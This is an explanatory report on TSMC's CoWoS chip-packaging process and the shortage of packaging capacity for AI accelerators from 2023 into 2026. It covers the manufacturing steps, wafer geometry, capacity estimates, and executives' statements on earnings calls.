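# The shortage of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for AI chips, 2023 to 2025, and its course since

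## What CoWoS is and why AI chips need it

Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS, is TSMC's process for joining several chips into one device. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs. Virtually all high-end AI accelerators, the processors built for training or running AI models, are packaged with CoWoS. Packaging is part of the back end of chipmaking, along with testing, and follows the front end, in which circuits are made on silicon wafers. In 2023, a shortage of CoWoS held back the supply of accelerators, although the processor chips that go into them were plentiful.

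Nvidia's H100, the best-known accelerator of that year, shows what the process is for. At its centre is one processor die, a single piece of processed silicon cut from a wafer. The die has an area of 814 mm² and contains 80 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2022). No one could make it much bigger, because the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers expose at most about 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at once. This maximum is called the reticle limit, and the industry also uses it as a unit of package size.

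The main memory therefore has to sit outside the processor die and be fast, because the processor constantly reads the AI model's parameters from it. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reports that six positions surround the processor. In the standard version, five hold HBM stacks and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for mechanical support.

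Each HBM stack has 1,024 data lines, sixteen times as many as an ordinary DDR5 memory module. Five stacks have 5,120 lines, which together carry about 3 terabytes a second. The lines also have to be short, because HBM saves energy by using wires that are millimetres long instead of centimetres long, as in ordinary memory.

A circuit board cannot provide such wiring. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) puts the finest spacing of wires on a board at about 0.15 mm. At that spacing, 5,120 wires side by side in one layer would take up 77 cm. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that TSMC can draw copper lines in silicon 0.8 micrometres wide, with gaps of the same width. The same 5,120 wires then need about 8 mm. Every processor package also has a substrate, a board-like base that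 connects it to the circuit board. AI chips use a type made with an insulating film called ABF, and Patel and colleagues judge that its wiring is not dense enough for HBM either. CoWoS adds an interposer, a thin layer between the dies and the substrate, whose fine wiring connects the dies to one another.

### From blank wafer to finished package

CoWoS is named for its order of assembly, in which chips go onto a wafer and pieces of that wafer then go onto substrates. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) lists the steps in the original version of the process.

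TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer 300 mm across. It etches deep, narrow holes in the wafer, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will later carry power and signals down through the interposer, but at this stage they reach only partway through the wafer. TSMC then builds several layers of copper wiring on top of the vias and plates tiny copper pillars tipped with solder onto the wiring. Although the interposer contains no transistors, making it resembles front-end chipmaking and needs similar equipment, so outside assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor have to buy their interposers from a chip manufacturer.

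The chip-on-wafer stage comes next. Machines place finished processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer wafer, where the connections are 30 to 60 micrometres apart, and an oven melts the solder. Resin fills the narrow gap beneath the dies to protect the joints from mechanical stress. A second resin, the moulding compound, encloses the dies. TSMC then turns the wafer over and grinds the back of the interposer until it is about 100 micrometres thick, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, which exposes the lower ends of the copper vias.

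In the last stage, TSMC puts larger solder bumps on the wafer's ground surface, cuts the wafer into individual modules and solders each module to its substrate. The package then gets a lid or a stiffening ring and goes to final test.

A fault in a bare interposer wastes only the interposer, but once the dies are soldered on, any later fault can also waste finished processors and memory. Manufacturers therefore test dies beforehand and attach only those known to be good. Lee (2012), in a tutorial from Amkor, listed misaligned dies, leftover soldering flux, warping and voids in the moulding compound among the things to control. Grinding can crack the thinned silicon, and a warped module may not join properly to its substrate. Amkor (2018) also offered an electrical test of half-assembled modules where the customer's design allows one. This test can avoid wasting a substrate on a bad module,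 but it comes too late to save the dies.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the loss for Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100 with two large processor dies. Its cost model assumes that the dies and memory in a failed package can't be recovered. The B200's 192 gigabytes of HBM alone are worth $2,880 at Epoch AI's central price of $15 a gigabyte. The packaging work costs much less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives a price of $17,000 for a wafer of the newer CoWoS version, which holds roughly 15 packages, or about $1,100 per package. If 95% of packages work, each good one uses up 1.05 sets of dies and memory. At 65%, the lowest yield in the B200 model's range, each good one uses up 1.54 sets.

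Testing dies before packaging does not catch every flaw. The first dies of Blackwell, the B200's generation, had a flaw that was discovered only after packaging, according to a Morgan Stanley note summarised in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Details What Caused NVIDIA Blackwell Hiccup*. The scrapped units wasted CoWoS capacity and HBM, both of which were already in short supply.

### Origin, and the two main versions

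CoWoS entered volume production in 2012 for a use unrelated to AI. The customer, Xilinx, made field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure. It placed four dies side by side on a 776 mm² interposer so that they worked as one very large chip. Xilinx did this mainly to save money. A single die of that size in the newest process would have had many defects, whereas interposers made with older, coarser technology were cheap and mostly usable.

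HBM first appeared in 2015, in an AMD graphics chip that Amkor packaged. Gaming cards gained little from the expensive memory, and AMD later returned to a cheaper kind. Data-centre processors gained far more, and Nvidia adopted HBM with its P100 in 2016. Even so, the CoWoS business stayed small. TSMC's *CoWoS®* product page lists a little over 60 chip designs in production or development by August 2019, seven years after CoWoS started. Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC executive, described its path from niche laboratory concept to industry standard in an interview with Ho (2026), in *Behind CoWoS (part 2)*.

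The original version, now called CoWoS-S, has an interposer made of one piece of silicon. It offers the finest wiring across its whole area, and Nvidia used it for the H100, but it is hard to make in large sizes. The H100's processor die and six memory positions of about 11 by 11 mm take up some 1,540 mm², or 1.8 reticles, not counting the gaps between them. To print an interposer that large, TSMC exposes two or four masks next to each other and lines up the wires at the seams. Hu and colleagues, all TSMC engineers, wrote that using more than four masks slows production badly and makes errors at the seams hard to control. They added that as interposers grow, far fewer fit on a wafer, one defect can spoil more silicon, and the thin silicon cracks or peels more easily. TSMC offers CoWoS-S up to 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 mm², and recommends other versions for larger interposers.

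CoWoS-L replaces the single sheet of silicon with several small silicon bridges. TSMC sets tested bridges and vertical copper posts on a carrier wafer, fills the space between them with moulding compound and adds a layer of wiring on each side. The wiring is dense only where two dies exchange data, and the rest of the interposer is mostly moulding compound and relatively coarse copper. This design needs no seams, and small bridges are much easier to make without defects. The moulding compound also absorbs some of the stress caused by silicon and the organic substrate expanding by different amounts when they heat up. Hu and colleagues built a test package with an interposer of 43 by 58 mm, three logic dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges, and it passed the industry's standard reliability tests.

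Nvidia needed CoWoS-L for Blackwell, whose two processor dies exchange 10 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. CoWoS-L is more complex than CoWoS-S, with more parts to place and more materials that can warp against each other. Epoch AI estimates that its yields started below the 95 to 99% of CoWoS-S and improved through 2025.

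Size was also a problem for CoWoS-L, but later in the process. In *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, another TSMC paper from 2023, Hou, Lee and colleagues expected interposers of five to six reticles to measure 75 to 85 mm on the long side, and wrote that mounting a module of that length on its substrate becomes the bottleneck. TSMC has since solved this problem. Jun He, its vice president for advanced packaging, announced in August 2026 that packages of 5.5 reticles were in volume production with yields above 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

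### How many packages fit on a wafer

Analysts usually measure CoWoS capacity in 300 mm interposer wafers per month. The number of accelerators produced also depends on the number of interposers per wafer, which falls quickly as packages get larger.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Assume square interposers, a reticle of 858 mm², an unusable 3 mm rim and no losses to defects or saw cuts. An interposer of *n* reticles then has a side of √(858*n*) mm. At a distance *y* from the centre of the wafer, the usable width is 2√(147² − *y*²) mm, which determines how many whole squares fit in each row.

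At 3.3 reticles, each square is 53.2 mm on a side and 17 fit, in rows of two, four, five, four and two. At 5.5 reticles, the side is 68.7 mm and 10 fit, in rows of three, four and three. At 14 reticles, the size on TSMC's roadmap for 2028, three fit, two side by side and the third centred above them.

| Interposer size | Area | Side | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Whole squares, rows shifted freely | Whole squares, straight cuts only |
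|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 mm² | 53.2 mm | 25.0 | 17 | 16 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 mm² | 68.7 mm | 15.0 | 10 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 109.6 mm | 5.9 | 3 | 2 |

The last column applies if the saw has to cut straight across the whole wafer in both directions. The wafer's round edge always leaves a good deal of area unused, and larger squares leave more. Seventeen interposers of 3.3 reticles each cover 68% of the wafer, while three of 14 reticles each cover 51%.

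Real interposers are often rectangular, but this barely changes how many fit on a wafer. A wafer holds about 20 rectangles of 43 by 58 mm, the size of the test interposer that Hu and colleagues built, compared with 21 squares of the same area.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 and, in its B200 cost model, assumes 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units. That works out to 12 or 13 units per wafer. The geometric method gives about 15 for a 3.5-reticle package, the size of TSMC's first CoWoS-L packages. The Epoch-based figure should be lower, because some of Nvidia's wafers that year carried older products and some packages failed. The comparison is rough because the two Epoch figures come from separate models.

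Suppose that TSMC doubles its capacity from 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month while its customers move from interposers of 3.3 reticles to 5.5. Output before losses rises by 18%, from 170,000 packages a month to 200,000. The percentage is sensitive to the assumptions because so few interposers fit on a wafer. TSMC's engineers take the reticle as about 830 mm², at which 18 of the smaller interposers fit instead of 17. Depending on the reticle area and the method of cutting, output rises by between 6 and 18%, although the number of wafers doubles.

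The larger packages hold more logic and memory. In the same example, the factory's total output of interposer area rises by 96%. TSMC's test packages hold three logic dies and eight HBM stacks at about 3 reticles, and six logic dies and twelve stacks at 4.8. The supply of computing power can therefore grow much faster than the number of accelerators. But for a buyer waiting for a given number of units, the larger packages use up most of the new capacity. In 2024, TrendForce reported industry sources' view that larger interposers were reducing the number of chips from each wafer and would keep CoWoS in short supply.

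## 2023 and 2024: the shortage appears and TSMC doubles capacity

In April 2023, TSMC forecast that its revenue would fall that year because its customers had too many unsold phone and PC chips. In TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 April, chief executive C. C. Wei described an "incremental" increase in AI-related demand and said it was too early to put a number on it. When an analyst asked about packaging, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said packaging revenue would be lower than in 2022 because customers wanted less. The analyst pressed for capacity plans, and Wei said a customer had phoned within the past two days to ask for a big increase in back-end capacity, especially CoWoS. TSMC was still evaluating the request.

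At TSMC's shareholders' meeting on 6 June 2023, chairman Mark Liu said that AI orders needed far more advanced packaging than the company could supply, and that it had to expand capacity quickly.

Wei explained the shortage on 20 July, in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). "For the front-end part, we don't have any problem to support," he said, but CoWoS capacity was very tight and TSMC could not fill all orders. He expected some relief in 2024, "probably towards the end". Asked how much capacity TSMC would add, he answered roughly "2x". Taken literally, that would have tripled the total, but TSMC later corrected the transcript to say that capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023.

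Liu was more cautious on the same call. He said nobody could extrapolate the short-term "frenzy" about AI into the long term, and TSMC could not predict whether demand would continue or flatten in 2024. Asked whether TSMC risked building too much packaging capacity, Wei said this was not the current concern.

In September 2023, Liu said that demand for CoWoS had tripled within a year, that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and that the shortage would take one and a half years to ease. If the 80% figure is right, 25% more capacity would have filled every existing order, and TSMC was already planning to double its capacity. The shortage outlasted that expansion, so most of it must have come from orders placed after September 2023. However, customers who expect to be refused may ask for less than they want, in which case the shortfall was more than 20% from the start.

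### How the date of relief moved

| Date | Speaker | Capacity promised | When supply would meet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 | Wei | None; a customer's request under evaluation | No date |
| 6 June 2023 | Liu | Rapid expansion, no figure | No date |
| 20 July 2023 | Wei | Double in 2024 compared with 2023 | Some relief, probably towards the end of 2024 |
| September 2023 | Liu | No new figure | In one and a half years, about March 2025 |
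| 19 October 2023 | Wei | Double by the end of 2024, with more in 2025 | No date |
| 18 January 2024 | Wei | Output to double in 2024, with more in 2025 | Shortage probably continuing into 2025 |
| 18 April 2024 | Wei | Probably more than double in 2024 | Not in 2024; TSMC would "try very hard" for 2025 |
| 18 July 2024 | Wei | More than double in 2024 and, he hoped, again in 2025 | Hoped for in 2025 or 2026 |
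| 17 October 2024 | Wei | More than double in 2024 and about double again in 2025 | No date; still not enough |

In July 2023, relief was forecast to be about 17 months away. A year later, Wei expected supply to stay very tight until "probably 2025" and hoped it would ease in 2026, again at least 17 months away. SiliconANGLE (2024) took his remarks to mean that capacity might need up to two years to catch up with demand.

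The promised increases also grew, though some were in capacity and others in annual output. Capacity is what the factories could make at a given moment, and output is what they made over a whole year. In October 2023, according to a transcript headed *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*, Wei said that capacity would double by the end of 2024 and that output would more than double from 2023 to 2024. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 10 units at the end of 2023 to 20 at the end of 2024, the 2024 average is 15. For output to more than double, the 2023 average must have been below 7.5, so TSMC must have already been growing fast in 2023 or have had idle lines early that year. Huang's April forecast of falling packaging revenue is consistent with idle lines but does not prove them, because it also covered other packaging, such as the kind TSMC uses for phone processors.

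Wei also gave longer-term growth rates, which were soon out of date. In January 2024, he expected CoWoS and TSMC's newer methods of stacking dies to grow by more than 50% a year for at least the next few years (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). TSMC later gave a figure of 60% a year for CoWoS capacity at a company symposium. When an analyst raised this figure in July, Wei said it was now "out of my mind" and that he was adding capacity wherever and whenever he could (TSMC, 2024). Growth of 60% a year multiplies capacity by about 2.6 in two years, compared with four if capacity doubles twice.

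The forecasts of demand explain much of this. In July 2023, processors for AI servers made up about 6% of TSMC's revenue, and the company expected that share to reach the low teens in five years. In April 2024, in the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), Wei forecast a share in the low teens for 2024 itself, and more than 20% by 2028. In 2023, TSMC had planned its packaging on the expectation that the share would reach the low teens about four years later than it did.

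TSMC described the growth of its CoWoS capacity almost entirely in multiples. In July 2023 Wei declined to give an exact number, and a year later he would not say which versions of CoWoS were growing fastest, because this would reveal what particular customers had ordered. Figures in wafers per month therefore come from analysts, who piece them together from equipment orders and talks with suppliers. Their estimates differed and were often revised. Many put capacity at roughly 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024. By those estimates capacity grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, which agrees with Wei's "more than double". This supports the analysts' growth rate but cannot confirm their wafer counts, because the same multiple could apply to any starting level.

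### Why TSMC had not built ahead

In early 2023, TSMC had little reason to add packaging lines. Advanced packaging had brought in about 7% of revenue in 2022, and the company expected it to bring in 6 to 7% of a smaller total in 2023. Packaging was also less profitable than making chips. Wei said in July 2024 that the gross margin on advanced packaging used to be "much lower than the corporate average", and that larger volumes and cost-cutting had since brought it close to the average.

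TSMC had also recently suffered from trusting its customers' orders. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, buyers who feared running out had ordered more than they needed. By October 2023, TSMC's 7-nanometre lines, which it had expected to be full, were running well below capacity. Wei blamed a steep fall in smartphone sales and a large customer that had delayed a product. In July 2024, an analyst asked how TSMC could be sure that the AI orders were real. Wei referred to this earlier period and said that TSMC would not repeat its mistake and was asking customers "to be more realistic". He thought that AI demand was more solid than the earlier boom, partly because TSMC had found AI useful in its own factories, and said that TSMC also had to wait in line for its customers' AI chips.

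Packaging capacity was cheap to add relative to TSMC's total capital spending. TSMC cut that spending to about $32 billion for 2023, and about 10% of it went to advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items together, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2023 Third Quarter Earnings Call Excerpts* (2023). The plan for 2024 was $28 to 32 billion, again with about 10% for the same group. TSMC therefore more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 on a budget of around $3 billion, which also covered the other items in that group. Most of its capital spending, 70 to 80%, went to the most advanced chipmaking processes.

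The packaging shortage also reduced TSMC's chip sales. Wei acknowledged this in July 2024, saying that the shortage limited his customers' growth and that more packaging would help TSMC sell its wafers. With hindsight, TSMC should have built some spare CoWoS capacity, since a spare line would have been a small loss if AI demand had faded. But it would have had to decide in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT was released and while it was spending heavily on other factories.

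### How TSMC adds packaging capacity

The machines on a CoWoS line work in sequence, so the slowest step limits the output of the whole line. Adding more machines for placing dies doesn't increase output if the grinders are already running all day, so TSMC has to add equipment for many steps at about the same time.

The equipment needs clean rooms, which have filtered air and a steady temperature, and a new building takes years. TSMC began work on its packaging plant in Zhunan, in northern Taiwan, in 2020 and opened it in June 2023. TSMC had decided on the plant long before the AI boom, so it was lucky to have space for new tools just as orders soared.

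Once TSMC had the space, it still had to wait for equipment. In October 2023, Wei said that TSMC was trying to more than double its capacity but was limited by its suppliers' capability or capacity. Packaging equipment makers were used to a small market and had to expand too. Trade reports that year gave delivery times of roughly six to nine months or more.

TSMC then has to hire and train operators and engineers. It also has to qualify the line, which means running test packages through the new machines, measuring the yield and checking that the packages survive heat, humidity and repeated temperature changes. Customers usually want to approve the results before they trust a new line with expensive processors and memory. TSMC did not say in its calls how long these steps take. In July 2024, an analyst asked what would most hinder the expansion of A16, a chipmaking process due in 2026. Wei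 answered that TSMC needs land, electricity and talented people whenever it adds capacity.

TSMC cannot always use capacity for one version of CoWoS to make another. On the July 2024 call, an analyst suggested that customers' move from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R (which has an organic interposer and no silicon bridges) might ease the shortage, because neither needs a large sheet of silicon. Wei answered "yes and no". Some tools serve every version, but each version also needs its own set. He said that the doubling TSMC had promised referred to all versions combined, so a customer could still be short of the version it needed even if total capacity doubled.

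TSMC also sent work to outside assembly companies. Wei said in April 2024 that these partners added to TSMC's own capacity but that the total was still not enough. Outside firms can most easily take over the last stage, mounting finished modules on substrates, because it resembles the packaging they already do. This frees space and staff at TSMC but does not relieve a shortage of interposers or of machines for the chip-on-wafer stage.

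TSMC announced or bought three large sites in these two years:

- **Tongluo.** In July 2023, TSMC announced a packaging plant in this northern Taiwanese science park for about NT$90 billion ($2.9 billion), with some 1,500 jobs. Plans reported at the time had volume production starting in 2027.
- **Chiayi.** In March 2024, Taiwan's government announced two TSMC packaging plants in a science park in the south of the island. Construction began in May, but in June workers found possible archaeological remains. TSMC stopped work on one plant and went ahead with the other. The original plan was for volume production in 2028.
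- **Tainan.** In August 2024, TSMC bought a disused display factory from Innolux, a Taiwanese maker of flat panels, for about NT$17 billion, or a little over $500 million.

Neither Tongluo nor Chiayi could add any capacity in 2024, and on the original timetables they would not have added any in 2025 or 2026 either. The doubling had to come from buildings that TSMC already owned and from its partners. The factory TSMC bought from Innolux cost less than a fifth of the sum planned for Tongluo, although that sum also covered equipment. TSMC still had to convert the factory and install tools, but because the building already existed, it saved the years needed to prepare a site and construct one.

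### Was CoWoS the limit on H100 output?

An H100 needs one good processor die, one place on an interposer wafer and five working stacks of HBM. The scarcest of these limits how many accelerators can be finished. TSMC's statements show that the dies were not the limit in 2023. TSMC was short of capacity for its 3-nanometre process in April 2023, but the H100 is made on its older 5-nanometre family of processes.

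Revenue figures support this. The 5-nanometre family made up 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2023 and 37% in the third, when the company's total revenue also rose by 10% in dollars. Revenue from the family therefore grew by about a third in one quarter. A manufacturer can only raise sales this fast if it already has spare production capacity. Huang attributed the growth to demand for phones and high-performance computing, which includes AI.

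Nvidia's remarks also suggest that packaging was limiting supply. In August 2023 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had qualified additional capacity and suppliers for key manufacturing steps such as CoWoS packaging. She expected supply to rise every quarter through the following year.

There is also strong evidence that memory was a second limit. In a July 2023 analysis, Patel and colleagues described CoWoS and HBM as the constraints on AI hardware. In October 2023, SK Hynix, the main supplier of the H100's memory, said it had already sold its entire 2024 output of HBM3 and HBM3E, the two newest generations. Micron, a smaller supplier, reported in March 2024 that its HBM for that year was sold out too.

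The fact that HBM was sold out does not settle whether HBM or CoWoS was scarcer. Memory makers sell HBM under contracts signed well in advance, and buyers order as many stacks as they expect to be able to package. HBM can therefore sell out even when CoWoS is the tighter limit, if the memory makers' output matches buyers' packaging plans. Better evidence would be finished memory piling up at TSMC, which would suggest that packaging was the limit, or CoWoS machines idle for lack of memory, which would suggest that HBM was. No public figures of this kind exist for 2023.

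TSMC's account of its own part of the supply chain is credible. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate a shortage that cost it sales and embarrassed it in front of customers. It also receives the HBM stacks for assembly, so it would have noticed if lines had stood idle for lack of them. On this evidence, CoWoS was most likely the tightest limit on H100 production in the middle of 2023. But more CoWoS alone might not have solved the problem. About 30 interposers of the H100's size fit on a wafer, by the geometric method used earlier for larger packages, so an extra 1,000 wafers a month would have required about 150,000 more HBM stacks a month from suppliers with little to spare.

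In 2023, Wei said that only packaging was short, but by July 2024 the capacity to make the chips themselves was tight too. When an analyst asked that month whether TSMC had enough 3- and 5-nanometre capacity for a possible rise in phone and PC sales, Wei said that supply was "very, very tight" and that TSMC was working to find enough for its customers through 2026.

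## 2025 and 2026: larger packages, more capacity and a continuing shortage

In early 2025, Nvidia was moving production from its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to Blackwell, so it needed less CoWoS-S and much more CoWoS-L. In mid-January, analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura reported that Nvidia was sharply cutting its CoWoS-S orders. Many investors took this as a sign that demand for AI chips was weakening.

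On 16 January, Wei told analysts that the order cuts were a rumour and that TSMC was still adding capacity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was in Taiwan that day, said Nvidia would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L and was increasing its total capacity. Nomura may still have been right about CoWoS-S, but orders for that older version were a poor measure of demand for packaging as a whole.

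TSMC's results for the year support Wei and Jensen Huang. Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Total revenue rose by 35.9% to $122 billion, so packaging sales grew by roughly 70%, from about $7 billion to more than $12 billion. These figures include packaging for phone processors, but growth of that size makes a general cut in AI orders unlikely.

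In April 2025, just after the date by which Liu had expected the shortage to ease, Wei said TSMC was working to double its CoWoS capacity again that year. In October, an analyst said even this doubling seemed insufficient and asked how much capacity TSMC would add in 2026. Wei gave no figure, but said in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that the company was still working to narrow the gap between demand and supply, as it had been three months earlier, and that front-end and back-end capacity were both very tight.

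Demand forecasts were rising as fast as factory capacity. During 2025, TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by about 45% a year from 2024 to 2029, reaching 6.4 times its 2024 level. In January 2026 it raised the expected growth rate to the mid-to-high 50s in percentage terms, which would bring that revenue to at least nine times its 2024 level. The packaging lines planned for the earlier forecast would not be enough to meet this demand.

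### What TSMC said in 2026

In January 2026, Wei said the main limit was wafers, not packaging. Cloud companies had told him that the supply of TSMC's chips was limiting them more than electricity was, and he agreed. He explained that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's planned spending of $52 to 56 billion in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029.

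Packaging was still scarce in 2026. In April, Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that advanced packaging was "very tight also" and that TSMC had to work with outside assembly companies. In July, he said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth."

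A month later, Jun He, the head of TSMC's packaging business, sounded much more relaxed. He said that capacity had roughly doubled in each of three years and was catching up with demand.

The two statements are compatible if Wei was describing the size of the gap and Jun He was describing its direction. In an estimate from June 2026, the gap was narrowing from about 20% to 10%. If TSMC could process 100,000 wafers a month and this covered 90% of demand, it would still be short by about 11,000 wafers a month. That is nearly as much as its entire capacity at the end of 2023, and would leave customers without a great many accelerators.

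They may also have been measuring demand differently. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC therefore lowers the total before deciding how much capacity to add, and checks that customers' data centres are really being built. Capacity could be catching up with TSMC's own estimate of demand while remaining well below what customers ask for.

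Both men also had reasons for their emphasis. Wei was answering a question about a competing Intel technology, and a severe shortage made it easier to present Intel as a help rather than a threat. Jun He had reason to reassure customers who might otherwise have their chips packaged elsewhere.

Later on the July call, however, Wei said that back-end capacity was "still in shortage mode, the gap is bigger", which fits poorly with the idea of a shrinking gap. He may have meant that the gap had grown, or only that it was larger than the one in wafers. Jun He's account of the trend is still plausible, since it agrees with the June estimate, but the shortage was not over in the summer of 2026.

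On the October call, Wei said that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. He said he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. Later that month, 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026) reported a rumour that TSMC would raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%. It also reported longer waits for both equipment and finished packages, which suggest that packaging was still scarce even if the rumour was false.

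### How large capacity became

Wafer counts still came from outside analysts. In April 2024, TrendForce forecast about 40,000 wafers a month for the end of that year and nearly twice as many for the end of 2025. DIGITIMES Research, a Taiwanese firm that follows the electronics supply chain, later expected a little over 65,000 for the end of 2025. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 93,000 for the end of 2026, and a few months later it raised this to between 120,000 and 130,000.

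If the three years in Jun He's remark were 2024 to 2026, capacity would double three times from the 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month estimated for the end of 2023, reaching 96,000 to 120,000 at the end of 2026. This rough estimate lies between Morgan Stanley's two forecasts.

The estimates show that capacity grew several times over, but they are too imprecise to establish whether the shortage was ending. Morgan Stanley revised its earlier figure by about a third, which is more than the 10 to 20% gap in the June 2026 estimate.

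Liu said in September 2023 that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. If that figure and the June estimate measure the same thing, the shortfall was still about 20% before it began to narrow. TSMC had multiplied its capacity in the meantime, but demand had grown just as fast.

TSMC's budget for the group that includes advanced packaging, testing and mask making also grew, from around $3 billion in 2024 to roughly $6 billion to $13 billion for 2026. The 2026 range is 10 to 20% of TSMC's total budget, which it had raised to between $60 billion and $64 billion by July. Analysts asked TSMC that month to report packaging separately, but Wei said he needed the freedom to move money to whichever tools were the bottleneck.

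### Wafers, memory, substrates and testers

In 2023, TSMC had enough wafers for Nvidia's processors but too little packaging capacity. By 2026, it was short of both. Hopper and Blackwell use TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process, as do the chips in high-end phones and many other AI chips. The newest HBM stacks can also have a 3-nanometre base die, so making more memory can require more of the same wafers.

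TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has built the amount it planned. In April 2026, it announced that it would make an exception for 3 nanometres and use the process in three more factories:

- **Tainan, Taiwan:** volume production from the first half of 2027.
- **Arizona:** from the second half of 2027, which TSMC later narrowed to the third quarter.
- **Japan:** from 2028.

In October, TSMC added another Tainan factory to its plans, due in the first half of 2028. None of these factories could help in 2026. Meanwhile, TSMC converted 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and tried to get more wafers out of its existing lines.

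In July, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and his colleagues assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers exceeded supply by 30 to 50%. Wei said only that the gap was very big. If the analysts' assumption was right, 23 to 33% of demand went unmet, compared with 10 to 20% for CoWoS in the June estimate, and wafers would have been scarcer than packaging overall. But a customer might have secured its wafers and still be waiting for packaging, which would explain why Wei named wafers as the bottleneck in January and packaging as a limit in July.

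Memory was also scarce. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix and Micron had sold their HBM output for 2026. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for phone and PC memory. Wei said in April that rising memory prices had already softened the phone and PC markets somewhat. In July he joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, which compared with less than 70% at TSMC.

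Less is known about the shortage of ABF substrates. Larger interposers need larger substrates with more wiring layers, which are harder to make without defects. Substrate makers depend on a special glass cloth that comes mainly from one Japanese company, Nittobo. In October, an analyst from Citi listed ABF with HBM and advanced packaging among the possible limits on AI chips. This shows that investors were worried about substrates, but it doesn't show how many accelerators the shortage held back.

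Testing equipment was a newer problem. In July, Wei said that it was in short supply and that some customers' products needed more of it than before. A package with more dies has more circuits and connections to check, so testing it can take longer. The shortage could therefore delay shipments even if TSMC finished more packages.

### Passing work to outside companies

TSMC's partners took on a growing share of the packaging. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would need about 595,000 CoWoS-type wafers in 2026. About 510,000 would come from TSMC and about 80,000, or one in seven, from Amkor and ASE.

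A former executive of ASE's subsidiary SPIL recalled that before 2017 it had built capacity for packaging similar to CoWoS, though only on a small scale. *日月光投控成長加速中 旗下矽品CoWoS、CPO背後共同貴人* (李, 2026) describes CoWoS services as SPIL's main source of growth. SPIL earned NT$20.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

But ASE soon ran short of capacity too. In June 2026, its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, told shareholders that demand had almost immediately used up all the capacity the company had prepared over several years, according to DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026). In October, ASE raised its 2026 investment plan by $1 billion to a record $11.5 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *先進封裝需求強勁！「這大廠」喊Q4營收增8% 目標價上看800元* (2026). That is close to the top of TSMC's budget range for packaging, testing and mask-making, although ASE's budget also covers ordinary packaging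 and other business.

The overflow then reached other firms. 三立新聞網's *隨台積先進製程起飛 台廠15強出列* (2026) names the testing company KYEC and the packaging company Powertech among those gaining work because TSMC could not meet demand. By late October, the leading packaging companies were at full capacity, and smaller Taiwanese firms such as OSE and Greatek expected more orders. Some of these orders were probably for ordinary packaging that larger companies no longer had room for.

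### Intel's EMIB-T

Intel's EMIB technology is an alternative to CoWoS for packaging AI chips. It places small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring dies, and needs no separate interposer. EMIB-T, a newer version, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help supply power to the latest HBM. Because the bridges sit in a rectangular substrate, a larger package doesn't use more of a round interposer wafer. Trade reports in late 2025 named Google and Meta as possible customers.

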